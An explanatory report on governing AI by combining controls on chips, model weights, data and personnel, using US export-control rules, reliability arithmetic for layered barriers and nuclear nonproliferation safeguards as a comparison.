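# Combined controls on AI: chips, model weights, data and personnel

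## What is controlled: chips, weights, data and people

Controls on AI inputs are government rules that limit who can obtain what is needed to build and run advanced artificial intelligence. The best known are the export controls on AI chips, aimed mainly at China, that the United States introduced in October 2022 and has revised several times since. Other laws and proposals cover model weights (the numbers a model learns in training), data and people. Each of these four inputs is a lever, meaning something a government can control to affect AI development. A combined regime is a set of rules that controls two or more levers for the same purpose.

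Most of the effort so far has gone into controlling chips, partly because advanced models need so many of them and partly because chips are much easier to police than files or ideas.

### What each lever contributes

To train a frontier model (one of the most capable general-purpose models of its day), a developer runs a learning program on an enormous collection of text, code and images. The model predicts the next piece of the data, and the program measures the error and adjusts the weights slightly to improve the next prediction. Chips do the arithmetic, and the largest models use tens of thousands of them at once. When training ends, the weights contain what the model has learned, and they fit on a few ordinary hard disks.

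Chips are also needed to run the trained model, a stage called inference. According to *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a study of the case for controlling chips, one running copy of a frontier model needs perhaps a few dozen chips. Anyone who obtains the weights can therefore skip training, the most expensive step, and start with modest hardware. Serving millions of users still takes thousands of chips, and Amazon's cloud division has estimated that inference makes up 90% of its workload.

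Developers of open-weight models publish the weights for anyone to download, while developers of closed-weight models keep them on their own servers and sell the model's outputs over a network. Competitors can use those outputs for distillation, in which a developer trains its own model on the outputs of a stronger one and gains some of its ability without copying its weights. Distillation belongs with the data lever because the outputs serve as training data.

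Companies can get around chip controls in a similar way. A company that cannot import chips can use remote access, which means renting time on chips in another country's data center and sending instructions over the network. A rule that only stops chips at the border does not prevent this.

People design the model, select and clean the data, and keep a long and costly training run from going wrong. They also know most of what the field calls algorithms: the structure of the network, the training method, and many small tricks that may be unknown outside the company. Better algorithms get more ability out of the same chips, but they are not a separate fifth lever, because a government can control them only through the people, code and papers that contain them. That means restricting the engineer who might change employers, the server that holds the code, or the decision to publish. Companies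 already do some of this for their own reasons. OpenAI, for example, disclosed far less about GPT-4 in 2023 than about GPT-2 in 2019.

### Why chips are the easiest to control

A government can control something more easily if it can detect its use, deny others access to it, and measure it. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* argues that, of the inputs to AI, only chips do well on all three counts.

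Large clusters of chips are easier to detect than stolen model weights, mainly because of their size. In 2023 Amazon announced a supercomputer with 20,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. A box of eight H100s draws 10.2 kilowatts, so the whole machine needs more than 25 megawatts before cooling. A load like that requires a permit, a grid connection and a very large building. A stolen file of weights requires none of these until someone runs it at scale, when the chips running it can be detected.

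Chips differ most from weights and know-how in how easily their owners can exclude other people. Whoever holds a chip can unplug it or refuse to let others use it, and two users cannot have the same chip's time at once. Even a hacker who breaks into a cluster loses access when the owner notices. A thief who copies weights leaves the original in place, so the owner may never find out. Finding out does not help much, because the owner cannot take the weights back, and the copy works as well as the original and can easily be copied again. Know-how is also impossible to take back. Once a researcher has explained a method to new colleagues or posted a paper about it, no order can make them or the paper's readers forget it. The US government tried in the 1970s to restrict access to the RSA encryption algorithm, and failed.

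It follows that lapses differ in size. If a smuggler gets a thousand chips past a control, the buyer has a thousand chips, and the next thousand have to run the same risk. One successful theft of weights hands over the whole model. (Stolen weights do go stale as newer models overtake them, which limits the damage without undoing it.)

Chips are simple to measure because they come in countable units with published specifications. People are nearly impossible to measure, because citation counts vary by field and favor older researchers, and privacy and freedom of association rightly limit how closely a government may look. A US rule of January 2025 in effect measured weights by the amount of computation chips performed to train them. It covered closed-weight models that took more than 10^26 operations to train and was rescinded within months, according to the Congressional Research Service's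 *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025).

| Lever | Can a government detect its use? | Can it exclude others? | Can it measure the lever? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | Yes, in large clusters; what they compute is harder to tell | Yes; the holder can refuse access or cut the power | Yes, by number and speed |
| Model weights | Copying, hardly; running them at scale, through the chips | Only until one copy escapes | Partly, by the computation spent on training |
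| Data | Hardly | Only while it stays private | Volume, yes; usefulness, hardly |
| People and their know-how | Jobs and travel, partly; what they tell each other, hardly | Partly, through visas and contracts | Poorly |

Chips are also easier to control because very few firms make them. A single manufacturer produces the large majority of the most advanced AI chips, and small groups of firms dominate chip design and the production of the lithography machines that print the circuits. A government with influence over those firms can apply controls to nearly all the world's advanced chips where they are made.

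All this makes chips easy to control only by comparison. An owner can hide a data center underground or inside another industrial site, though as of 2024 nobody had shown this for an AI supercomputer. Even when a data center is visible, an observer can't see what its chips are computing, and power use alone cannot distinguish AI training from a climate simulation. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026), a review by a computer engineer, reports that software can recognize AI training from signs such as power draw and network traffic with 95% accuracy across ten types of model. That result comes from settings where the operator cooperates, and nobody has systematically tested it against an operator who disguises the work.

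Ansari also lists capabilities that export controls on chips rely on but do not provide: checking who uses a chip after its sale, spotting diversion through third countries, keeping barred users from renting equivalent chips, and noticing when a buyer makes up for weak chips by combining many of them.

### How an export control works

The chip controls are legally a permission system, though people often call them a ban, and a government can tighten or loosen that system at several points. In the United States, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, writes and enforces the rules.

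The US Commerce Control List describes goods, software and technology by their technical characteristics, and advanced AI chips have their own entry, 3A090. Whether an exporter needs a license depends on the item's entry and its destination. Exporters also need a license to supply the firms and people named on a separate Entity List, whom the government regards as acting against US security or foreign policy interests.

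The license policy tells officials how to judge an application. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), applications to send listed chips to China face a presumption of denial, while applications for many other destinations that need a license get a presumption of approval. The presumption of approval does not apply to a buyer whose parent company is headquartered in China, wherever the buyer is located. When officials announce a "prohibition", they usually mean a license requirement combined with a presumption of denial. *Understanding the Biden Administration’s Updated Export Controls*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS, describes the prohibition on high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips depend on, in these terms.

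Licensing policy can change without a change to the control list. In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for exports of Nvidia's H200 and less powerful chips from the United States to China. Among other conditions, a seller's shipments of a product to China may not exceed half of what it has shipped to customers in the United States, and the recipient must screen remote users. BIS expected about 100 more applications a year, because firms are more likely to apply when refusal is not the default. The number of refused licenses is therefore a poor measure of how much trade a control has stopped, since many sellers never apply.

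US export controls also cover some goods made abroad. The foreign direct product rule extends them to specified goods that a foreign firm makes with US technology, software or equipment. Samsung and SK Hynix, both South Korean, make much of the world's high-bandwidth memory, and the rule covers that memory because both companies use American chipmaking machines.

A list needs a yardstick, and for AI chips the main one is total processing performance (TPP). It is the chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, times the bit length of the numbers in each operation:

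TPP = operations per second (in trillions) × bit length

Chips work faster on shorter numbers, so multiplying speed by bit length puts different kinds of arithmetic on one scale. In the Bureau of Industry and Security's worked example, 600 trillion operations per second at 8 bits and 300 trillion at 16 bits both come to 4,800, the threshold in the 2023 rule. If a chip's score varies with bit length, the highest score counts.

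NVIDIA lists the SXM version of the H100 at 3,958 trillion operations per second at 8 bits. That figure assumes sparsity, a shortcut that lets the chip skip some multiplications by zero. Speeds are half as high without sparsity, according to an H100 datasheet from NVIDIA (2024), and the rule counts only the lower speed. So the H100 has a TPP of 1,979 × 8, or roughly 15,800, which is more than three times the threshold. This is also below 21,000, the ceiling for case-by-case review in the 2026 revision, so the chip can be on the control list and still be open to sale in China.

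The entry also uses performance density, which is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimeters. A chip with a TPP of only 1,600 falls under the strictest part of the entry if its performance density is 5.92 or more. BIS introduced both measures after Nvidia designed chips for China that fell just below the earlier limits.

### Denial, delay and detection

A control can aim for denial, delay or detection. Denial means the target never gets the capability, or at least not while it matters. Delay means the target gets it later. Detection means others learn what a developer is doing in time to respond, even if the control itself stops nothing.

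According to the Congressional Research Service, the stated aims of the US chip controls combine the first two purposes, since they are to restrict China's access to advanced chips and to slow its development of competitive capabilities. An example of detection alone is the October 2023 executive order that required American companies to report training runs above 10^26 operations but did not prohibit any. President Trump's administration revoked the order in January 2025.

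That order also differed from the chip controls in its target. A control can target a rival state or every developer, including the government's own companies. When the target is a rival, those companies carry on and secrecy helps, so it makes sense to keep weights closed and hire away the rival's best engineers. These measures are less useful for slowing AI everywhere, because closed weights do not slow the company that holds them and an engineer who changes laboratories is still building AI. A global slowdown also requires ways for countries to check on each other, but Ansari finds that the devices most useful for verifying a treaty, such as meters built into chips, are among the least developed. Ansari cites an estimate that on-chip mechanisms would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread widely enough.

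A control regime can delay a rival without permanently denying it any level of computation. The computation that went into notable AI models doubled about every six months from 2010 to 2023. Suppose a chip control holds a rival to a quarter of the leader's computation, and both sides keep growing at that pace. The rival is then two doublings behind, so it reaches every level the leader does, but one year later. That year may be worth a great deal or very little, depending on what the leader does with it.

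The calculation assumes that nothing makes up for the missing chips. In practice, the rival could turn to stolen weights, a stronger model's outputs, experienced engineers or rented computing time, and each could shorten the year's delay. This is a reason to control more than chips. But each added control requires licensing officers, investigators and patience from allies, which could instead go toward lowering chip thresholds or pursuing smugglers harder. A combined regime is therefore justified only if it produces more delay or detection than putting the same effort into tighter chip controls.

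## When extra layers help and when the weakest one decides

Whether a second control adds much depends on whether a violator has to get past both controls or just one. Controls on AI inputs include both cases. If the violator has to get past both, two mediocre controls can work as well as a good one. If getting past either is enough, the violator picks the easier one, and the harder one hardly matters.

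### Barriers in a row and alternative routes

Take three checks that a chip smuggler has to pass one after another: a license application, a customs inspection, and a visit to the buyer's premises after delivery. Suppose each check misses 30% of violations, and a violation that slips past one check is no likelier than any other to slip past the next. The share that gets past all three is

0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.027

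or 2.7%. This is the idea behind defense in depth, which means protection by several barriers in a row. None of the three checks is any good by itself, but together they stop nearly everything.

Alternative routes, by contrast, make controls easier to evade. Suppose a company that cannot legally import chips could smuggle them, order them through a shell company, buy them second-hand or rent them abroad. If a government blocks each route with probability 0.9, all four blocks hold with probability 0.9⁴, or about 0.66. A company that can try every route therefore gets through about a third of the time, even though each block is far more effective than any of the smuggler's three checks.

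A company that gets only one try does better if it knows where to look. Suppose one route holds with probability 0.6 and the other three with 0.9. A company that picks blindly gets through 17.5% of the time, and a company that knows the weak spot gets through 40% of the time. If the government raises the three strong routes to 0.99, the blind company's chances fall to about 11%, but the informed company's stay at 40%. This is the weakest-link problem: overall protection is only as good as the least protected route. (Against a company that can try all four in turn, strengthening the other three does help a little, but the chance that everything holds can never rise above 0.6.)

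Reliability engineers call the four routes a series system, because the whole fails as soon as one part does, and the three checks a parallel system, which fails only when every part does. The names seem backwards if one pictures a smuggler, who takes only one of the routes but must pass the checks one after another.

The same pair of controls can give very different results in the two arrangements. Suppose each control misses 30% of attempts. A violator who has to beat both succeeds 9% of the time, while one who can succeed by beating either succeeds 51% of the time. Yet adding the second control makes a bigger difference when beating either is enough. Without it, the violator would always use the open route, so adding it cuts the success rate from 100% to 51%, compared with a cut from 30% to 9% when both must be beaten. The weakest-link problem is therefore a reason to cover more levers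 and a reason against tightening the one that is already tightest.

The economist Jack Hirshleifer worked out in 1983 how these structures affect cooperation when several parties have to supply the protection. Varian's *System Reliability and Free Riding* restates the results and illustrates the structures with city walls. In the weakest-link case, the citizens build one wall of uneven height and attackers come over at the lowest point, so safety depends on whoever makes the least effort. Nobody gains by building their stretch higher than that of the neighbor who cares least, so that neighbor sets the level for everyone. In the best-shot case, there are several walls and only the highest matters, so safety depends on whoever makes the most effort. The party that gains most relative to its costs builds a wall and the others free-ride. Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989) ran laboratory experiments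 with paired decisions like these, reported in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*. The results supported the prediction that free riding is least in the weakest-link case and greatest in the best-shot case.

Chip controls include both cases. A country that is the only source of some machine can deny it to a rival without anyone's help. Stopping remote access requires cooperation from every country that hosts suitable data centers. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026), a paper by a Brazilian government adviser, cites a 2024 count of 30 countries whose public cloud regions offer the graphics processors used for AI. If each of the 28 countries other than the United States and China independently had a 0.99 probability of keeping a barred user out, there would be about a 0.75 probability that all 28 did so. Varian derives the general result that weakest-link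 systems become less reliable as more parties join, because a larger group is more likely to include someone who finds the effort burdensome.

### When barriers fail together

The 2.7% figure assumes that the checks fail independently, and accident researchers have long known that real barriers often don't fail independently. The psychologist James Reason (1990), in *The contribution of latent human failures to the breakdown of complex systems*, traced several disasters to many causes that coincided, each necessary but none sufficient alone. Reason (2000), in *Human error*, compared barriers to slices of Swiss cheese whose holes keep opening, closing and moving. Harm gets through only when the holes in many slices line up.

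Reason attributes the holes to active failures and latent conditions. Active failures are the mistakes and violations of people on the spot. Latent conditions come from earlier decisions by designers and managers, such as understaffing or unworkable procedures, and may lie dormant for years. Latent conditions matter more for a combined regime because one can open a hole in several slices at once. If the same understaffed office handles licenses for chips, weights and foreign engineers, all three controls are weakened. A single active failure can do this too, as when the operators at Chernobyl switched off one safety system after another.

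AHRQ's *Swiss Cheese Model*, an explanation of Reason's idea by the US agency for health-care quality, gives an example from surgery. Three checks guard against operating on the wrong side of the body: the labels on the X-rays, a mark the surgeon makes when first meeting the patient, and a last look at the records and the mark in the operating room. An emergency can defeat all three, which makes it a common-cause failure, where one event defeats several barriers. The technician hurries and mislabels the film, the patient is unconscious and can't confirm the site, and the surgeon arrives with no time to check anything.

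The effect on the smuggler's three checks is large. Suppose all three rely on the same company registry, and in 10% of cases the smuggler has a forged entry there that defeats them all. Each check still misses 30% of violations overall, so it must miss a share *q* of the remaining cases such that

0.1 + 0.9*q* = 0.3

which makes *q* about 0.22. The share of violations that gets past all three checks is then

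0.1 + 0.9*q*³ ≈ 0.11

or 11%, four times the earlier figure. An auditor who tested the checks one at a time would notice nothing, because each still misses 30%.

A fourth check that relies on the same registry lowers the 11% only to 10.2%, and adding more checks can't bring it below 10%. Halving the share of forged entries instead lowers the 11% to 6.7%, even if each check on its own is no better than before. Repairing a weakness that barriers share can therefore help more than adding another barrier.

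Engineers look for shared weaknesses among parts that resemble each other. The US nuclear regulator, the NRC, uses risk-model guidance that groups components with a high potential to fail together, usually ones with a similar purpose, manufacturer, maintenance or environment. By that standard, two licensing rules belong in the same group if one office enforces both using the same list of suspect firms, but a lock on a company's servers and a visa interview probably don't belong together. The NRC also warns that analysts can overestimate the potential for common-cause failure. Someone who assumed that any two controls would fail together would see no reason to add a second one.

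Varian's row of walls is the extreme case. Anyone who can climb the highest wall can climb the rest, so the lower walls add nothing. Likewise, if 30% of violators are skilled enough to beat all three checks and the rest can't beat any, each check misses 30% of violators, and so do all three together. A national intelligence service may be skilled enough to beat all three.

### Opponents who look for the gap

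Accident models assume that nobody is trying to cause the accident. Perneger (2005), in *The Swiss cheese model of safety incidents*, notes that Reason's model emphasizes randomness rather than deliberate action. The model also doesn't specify whether to fix a weakness in an existing layer (plug a hole) or add another layer (add a slice). Perneger asked 85 health-care professionals who said they knew the model well how to make a system safer, allowing more than one answer. Perneger considers both plugging a hole and adding a slice correct, but 76 people chose the first and only 27 chose the second.

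A smuggler or a spy studies the barriers and looks for a gap to exploit. Bier and Abhichandani (2012), in *Optimal Allocation of Resources for Defense of Simple Series and Parallel Systems*, conclude that defending against such an opponent is a game theory problem, because the best defense and the best attack depend on each other.

In *Nature plays with dice*, Golany, Kaplan and colleagues (2009) compared a defender who faces chance events at several sites with one who faces a deliberate attacker, and solved both problems exactly. They found that when the threat is chance, the defender should concentrate resources on the sites where each dollar does the most good, but when an attacker chooses the target, the defender should spread resources to reduce the possible damage at the most vulnerable sites. The sites correspond to alternative routes, any one of which is enough for the attacker.

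A determined opponent may also decide not to try. In Varian's model of one attacker and one defender, the outcome depends on each side's cost of effort relative to what it stands to gain. If the defender's ratio is lower, the attacker gives up and the defender does just enough to deter it. If the defender's ratio is higher, the defender has to make the greatest effort it can and the attacker keeps trying. The miss rate of a control that is easy to run and hard to beat therefore understates its value, because some violators never try. But a government that thinks advanced AI will determine its security has a lot to gain, and may try anyway.

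### How AI inputs fit together

A developer who trains a frontier model from scratch needs chips, data and people. If each had a single source, firmly denying any one of them would be enough to stop the developer, and a government would do best to put its effort where it would achieve the most.

Spending the whole budget on one control can work much better than splitting it. In a hypothetical case, each million dollars spent on chip controls halves the share of violations they miss, while each million spent on personnel controls cuts the share they miss by only a fifth. Without any spending, both miss everything. Spending four million dollars on chip controls reduces the share of violations missed to 6%. Spending two million on each reduces it only to 16% (0.25 × 0.64).

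Now suppose that a fifth of violations will get past chip controls however much the government spends on them. Spending four million dollars on chip controls then lets 20% of violations through, while the even split still lets 16% through. The second control is worth funding because more money can't close the gap in the first.

In practice most inputs have several sources, and there is more than one way to end up with a capable model:

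| Way to get a capable model | Chips | Other inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Train from scratch | Tens of thousands for the largest models | Large amounts of data, many specialists |
| Train on a stronger model's outputs (distillation) | Fewer | Access to those outputs, some specialists |
| Run stolen or published weights | A few dozen for one copy, thousands to serve many users | The weights, a few engineers |

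The developer needs every input listed in a row, so controls on those inputs work as successive barriers. But the developer can choose among rows, which brings back the weakest-link problem. Azaiez and Bier (2004) derived optimal defenses for systems that combine these two structures, though they had to assume that the cost of attacking a component rises linearly with what the defender spends on it.

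Every row requires chips and skilled people, but the last requires far fewer chips than the first. A control that can stop someone buying enough chips to train from scratch may therefore be useless against someone buying enough to run stolen weights. Suppose chip controls defeat 90% of attempts to train from scratch, 60% of attempts at distillation and 20% of attempts to run stolen weights. A rival that knows this will steal weights and succeed 80% of the time, and tighter limits on large clusters won't change that. If the government instead makes developers guard their weights well enough to stop 70% of thefts, stealing weights succeeds only 24% of the time. The rival then turns to distillation, which succeeds 40% of the time. Together, the chip controls and weight security have halved the rival's chances, and any further money should go toward preventing distillation.

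(A rival pushed from one row to another may end up with a weaker or older model even when it succeeds.)

### Four premises behind a combined regime

The argument for controlling several levers, instead of putting the same effort into chips, needs four things to be true:

1. Every single lever leaks.
2. The leaks are largely independent.
3. Getting past one lever still leaves the violator short of another input.
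4. The added delay is worth the added cost.

Controls on AI have gaps. Gomes cites a smuggling network that used falsified shipping papers to move at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips in about seven months. The US Department of Justice had broken it up by December 2025. Gomes also compares five threats from open-weight models with four layers of protection (hardware, software, institutions and legal liability) and finds that no layer deals with all of them. For example, Gomes lists no software protection against sanctions evasion.

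A defender of chip controls can accept all this and still argue that the controls work even if some chips get through. At around $30,000 a chip, $160 million buys some 5,000 chips, while the largest training runs use tens of thousands. The arithmetic above assumes that a check either holds or fails. That assumption suits weights better than chips, because a single theft takes the whole model, while chips are smuggled in batches. To settle the matter, we would need to know the total that gets through as a share of what a frontier developer needs. Seizures don't give that figure, because they count only the shipments that were caught.

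Two separate searches could give a rough estimate of how many smuggling networks exist. If customs officers find 20 networks and journalists find 15, with five on both lists, then customs found a third of the journalists' networks. This suggests customs found about a third of all networks, which would put the total at about 60. The estimate is too low if both groups worked from the same tips.

It is harder to defend the assumption that the controls fail independently. The same agency may write the rules for several of them, the same intelligence reports may guide their enforcement, and the same trade negotiation may relax them all. A rival state can also assign one organization to smuggle chips, steal weights and recruit engineers. The calculation for the forged registry entry then applies, and extra layers lose much of their benefit.

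To measure how independent two controls are, an investigator would check how often developers who got past one also got past the other. Suppose controls on chips and on weights each miss 30% of attempts, and a violator has to beat both. If 30% of those who beat the first also beat the second, the controls are independent and 9% of attempts succeed. If 60% do, 18% succeed. The investigator would have to count failed attempts as well as successful ones, and include attempts under way when a government changed its policy, since a political decision can lift every control on the same day.

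A violator who obtains one input is still held back by a shortage of others in some cases but not all. Ten thousand smuggled chips are of little use without people who can keep a training run going. But a thief with a copy of the weights can skip training, so controls on training data and on the engineers who train models are no barrier. More generally, the effect depends on how easily more of one input makes up for less of another, which economists call the elasticity of substitution. One test is to look at a developer who lost one input and had plenty of the others. If its models fell behind and stayed behind, the inputs are complementary. If it soon caught up by other means, they are alternatives, and the regime has to cover all of them.

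The delays from two controls add up in full only when a rival has to overcome one before starting on the other. Suppose chip controls would hold a rival back by 12 months and restrictions on hiring engineers by eight. A rival that looks for chips and recruits engineers at the same time is ready after 12 months, so the hiring restrictions add no delay. They add the full eight months only if the rival can't start recruiting until the chips arrive. Even when they add no delay, they could be worth having as insurance, since eight months of delay would remain if the chip controls collapsed.

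An extra layer can even do harm. In *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004), the political scientist Scott Sagan warned that adding guards at nuclear sites could make them less secure. One reason is that people make less effort when they count on others. In Sagan's illustration, a lone guard is 75% effective, and each additional guard makes every guard 15 percentage points less effective, so six guards provide no protection.

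In *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, Bunn (2004) replied that this collapse comes from the assumed numbers. If each new guard instead multiplies everyone's effectiveness by 0.85, protection peaks at about 92% with five guards and then declines slowly. With a multiplier of 0.95, it climbs to nearly 100%. No public data showed which curve was right. Bunn agreed that adding guards quickly causes problems, including overtime, thinner background checks and shorter training. An export control office that took on controls for model weights and personnel without more staff could expect similar problems.

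Extra controls can also reduce visibility. Gomes argues that restricting access to models without offering a supervised alternative drives users from auditable services to smugglers, offshore providers and private machines. An added control might then delay a rival but also make its activity harder to see, which is a bad trade for a government that relies on detection.

Bunn proposed settling the argument about guards by using results from mock attacks to find out how the size of a guard force affects its performance. US nuclear plants already staged these attacks, with equipment like that used in laser tag. The defenders knew when an exercise was coming, so the results somewhat overstated their performance, but the exercises still exposed weaknesses that the plants could fix. A government could test its AI controls similarly by hiring teams to pose as buyers, renters of computing time and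 job applicants. If it ran the trials before and after moving staff from chip controls to another type of control, it could compare how much each use of the same budget slowed the teams.

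## How nuclear controls combine material, know-how and people

For decades, governments have controlled several inputs to nuclear weapons at once, so the nonproliferation regime can show how layered controls work in practice. A bomb program needs plutonium or highly enriched uranium, the equipment to make it, and people who know how to turn it into a weapon. Different bodies control each of these.

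Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in force since 1970, every member except five recognized nuclear powers promises not to acquire nuclear weapons. Those members also accept safeguards, the accounting and inspections by which the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in Vienna checks that nuclear material is not diverted to weapons. Other layers have grown up around safeguards:

| Layer | Who runs it | What it can stop or reveal | What it misses |
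|---|---|---|---|
| Accounting for declared material | IAEA | Removal of plutonium or uranium from civilian plants | Undeclared material; small losses at large plants |
| Wider declarations and access | IAEA, in states that agree | Hidden plants, given a clue to where they are | Sites that leave no clue |
| Lists of sensitive exports | 48 supplier governments | Purchases of reactors, enrichment equipment and special parts | Homemade parts; sellers elsewhere |
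| Secrecy and limits on foreign assistance | National governments | Publication of weapon designs; unlicensed consulting | Independent discovery |
| Reliability programs for staff | Departments that hold weapons or material | Insiders who are unfit or untrustworthy | Bad habits that a whole unit shares; people who have left |

### Accounting for nuclear material

Under the IAEA's 1972 model safeguards agreement, reprinted in the *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026), the objective of safeguards is the "timely detection of diversion of significant quantities of ...", along with deterrence through the risk of early detection. Safeguards are therefore designed to detect diversion rather than block it, and an inspector who finds plutonium missing can report it but can't take it back.

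The accounting resembles stocktaking in a shop:

1. The operator divides a plant into areas, and the state declares how much nuclear material each one holds.
2. The operator records everything that enters or leaves an area. The opening stock plus these changes is the book inventory.
3. At intervals the operator measures what is actually there, which is the physical inventory, and inspectors take measurements of their own.
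4. The agency subtracts the physical inventory from the book inventory. The difference is the "material unaccounted for".

Suppose an area starts the year with 100 kg of plutonium, receives 800 kg and ships 790 kg, so its book inventory is 110 kg. If the physical inventory comes to 105 kg, 5 kg is unaccounted for. Someone may have stolen it, or it may be stuck inside the pipes. It may never have existed, because every measurement has some error.

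The IAEA's safeguards glossary defines a significant quantity as roughly the amount of nuclear material from which a bomb can't be ruled out, allowing for losses in manufacture. For plutonium, this is 8 kg. For uranium, it is 25 kg of uranium-235 if the uranium is highly enriched (at least 20% uranium-235), and 75 kg of uranium-235 if it is below 20%, since that material needs further enrichment first.

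At a large plant, the loss of even a significant quantity is hard to detect. If the measurement error in the example is 1% of the 800 kg that passes through, the standard error is 8 kg, which is one significant quantity. An agency that accepts one false alarm in 20 annual checks would have to ignore any difference below about 13 kg. If errors are normally distributed, it would then detect a theft of 8 kg only about a quarter of the time. It would almost certainly detect the same theft at a plant a tenth of the size with the same percentage error. Accounting also works well wherever inspectors can count items, such as sealed fuel assemblies, instead of weighing powders and liquids.

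A state that wants to cheat can exploit the error by removing a little material at a time, which the glossary calls diversion into "material unaccounted for". It can also replace real fuel assemblies with dummies, or borrow material from another plant while inspectors visit. Cameras and seals make these tricks harder. In 2025 the agency maintained nearly 1,400 cameras and verified more than 24,000 seals, according to Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026).

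Detecting a loss is useful only if there is time to respond. The glossary estimates that a state with everything else ready would need 7 to 10 days to turn plutonium or highly enriched uranium metal into bomb components. It would need one to three weeks if it started from pure compounds, one to three months from spent reactor fuel, and three to 12 months from low-enriched uranium. The agency's traditional timeliness goals are to detect a diversion within one month for plutonium or highly enriched uranium that has not been in a reactor, three months for the same materials in spent fuel, and a year for low-enriched uranium. The one-month goal is longer than the shortest conversion times, so a well-prepared state could finish the components before the next inspection. More frequent inspections would close that gap but cost more and disrupt the plants more.

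The model agreement also leaves some material outside the accounts. Full accounting starts only once uranium is pure enough to make into fuel or to enrich, so it excludes mines and ore processing. A state may also withdraw material for a military use other than explosives, such as submarine reactors, after it makes an arrangement with the agency.

### Looking for undeclared sites

The most serious gap was that a state could leave a whole plant out of its declaration. The agreement covered all the nuclear material in a state's peaceful activities, but in practice inspectors went to declared sites. According to NTI (2021), a nonprofit that works on nuclear threats, Iraq and North Korea easily got around the system, which showed its flaws. The IAEA responded with the Additional Protocol, a further agreement with a 1997 model text.

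A state that adopts the protocol must declare much more to the agency, including its uranium mines, fuel-cycle research that uses no nuclear material, factories that make items such as centrifuge rotor tubes, and general plans for the next ten years. It must also describe every building on each nuclear site. Inspectors can visit many of these places on 24 hours' notice, or two hours' notice when they are already inspecting the site. They can also collect dust, soil or water, which may hold traces of enriched uranium or plutonium long after the owner has moved the equipment.

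These rights have limits. The protocol forbids the agency to check the extra declarations "mechanistically or systematically", so visits have to be selective. A state may restrict what inspectors see to protect commercial secrets, as long as the agency can still do its job. If the state can't provide access to a place the agency picks for sampling, it only has to make every reasonable effort to meet the agency's requirements at a nearby place or by other means. The right to visit a site within a day also helps inspectors little if they don't know the site exists.

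If a state has both agreements and the agency finds no sign of diversion or hidden activity, the agency can draw what it calls the broader conclusion, that all the state's nuclear material remains in peaceful use. It can't draw this conclusion for a state with only the older agreement.

### Equipment and know-how

Supplier controls apply earlier, when a state is still trying to get the means to produce nuclear material. Under Article III.2 of the NPT, members may not supply certain material and specially designed equipment to states without nuclear weapons unless safeguards apply (quoted in the *NPT Briefing Book 2026*, chapter on export controls). The treaty doesn't list the equipment. In 1971 a group of exporters, the Zangger Committee, began to draw up a "trigger list" of items whose export triggers a requirement for safeguards.

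The Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG), founded after India's 1974 nuclear test, has export guidelines in two parts. Part 1 covers nuclear material, reactors, enrichment and reprocessing plants, and the technology behind them. Part 2 covers dual-use items, such as high-strength steel and certain machine tools, which have ordinary industrial uses but could also make a major contribution to a bomb. The conditions for Part 1 exports include physical protection and controls on passing the item to a third country (Nuclear Suppliers Group, 2026).

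The Nuclear Suppliers Group's guidelines have no legal force of their own. Its 48 member countries carry them out through national law, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Nuclear Suppliers Group*. The United States divides the job among the Energy Department, the Commerce Department and the commission. Relying on national law lets a buyer go to a country with weaker licensing, order parts just below the listed specification, or hide behind a middleman, as customers of the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan's supply network did.

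The UN Security Council adopted Resolution 1540 in April 2004, soon after that network came to light. It requires every UN member, including those outside the NPT and the NSG, to pass laws banning non-state actors from acquiring nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, and to maintain export controls, border controls and security for related materials. A committee reviews government reports, but it has no inspectors and can't punish governments that fail to enforce their laws.

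Know-how is harder to control than equipment, and the United States has gone unusually far in trying. The Atomic Energy Act defines Restricted Data as all data on the design of nuclear weapons, the production of plutonium and enriched uranium, and the use of these materials to produce energy, unless the government has declassified the data or removed them from the category. Unlike most US secrets, which become secret when an official classifies them, Restricted Data is secret from the moment it exists, even if a private citizen works it out at home, so lawyers call it "born secret". In 1979 the government persuaded a court to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. The government dropped the case after similar information appeared elsewhere.

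Secrecy also can't prevent independent discovery. Between 1964 and 1967, the Lawrence Livermore weapons laboratory asked a few young physicists with no experience of such work to design a nuclear bomb from public sources. They produced a credible design but had no plutonium to build it. Nuclear controls can still work if much of the secret knowledge gets out, because they also restrict the material.

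Much useful nuclear knowledge is not secret, so the United States regulates assistance through a rule, 10 CFR Part 810. Americans must have the Energy Department's authorization before they help a foreign nuclear program, including through training and advice as well as blueprints. The rule itself grants this authorization for civilian work in a list of approved countries. Work in other countries needs individual approval, as does sensitive work such as enrichment in any country. The rule also covers technology passed to a foreign national inside the United States.

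Consulting involves no shipment for customs officers to inspect, so enforcement depends largely on finding out who is advising whom. Allen Ho, an engineer and naturalized US citizen, recruited American experts to help a Chinese state nuclear company without authorization. He pleaded guilty in 2017 and was sentenced to two years in prison, but the scheme had begun in the 1990s.

Governments have also tried to make selling knowledge less tempting. After the Soviet Union collapsed, the United States, the European Union, Japan and Russia set up a center in Moscow that paid former weapons scientists to do civilian research. Licensing rules could not have stopped these scientists from emigrating.

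### People with access

The main risk inside the nuclear establishment is someone who already has permission to be there. The US Defense Department's Personnel Reliability Program covers people who handle nuclear weapons or could affect their launch. Before a commander certifies candidates, officials interview them and review their background investigations, medical histories and service records. Checks continue for as long as they hold the job. Supervisors, medical staff, colleagues and the person concerned must all report anything that might affect that person's reliability. A commander can take someone off duty for a few days because of a strong painkiller, or permanently for drug abuse.

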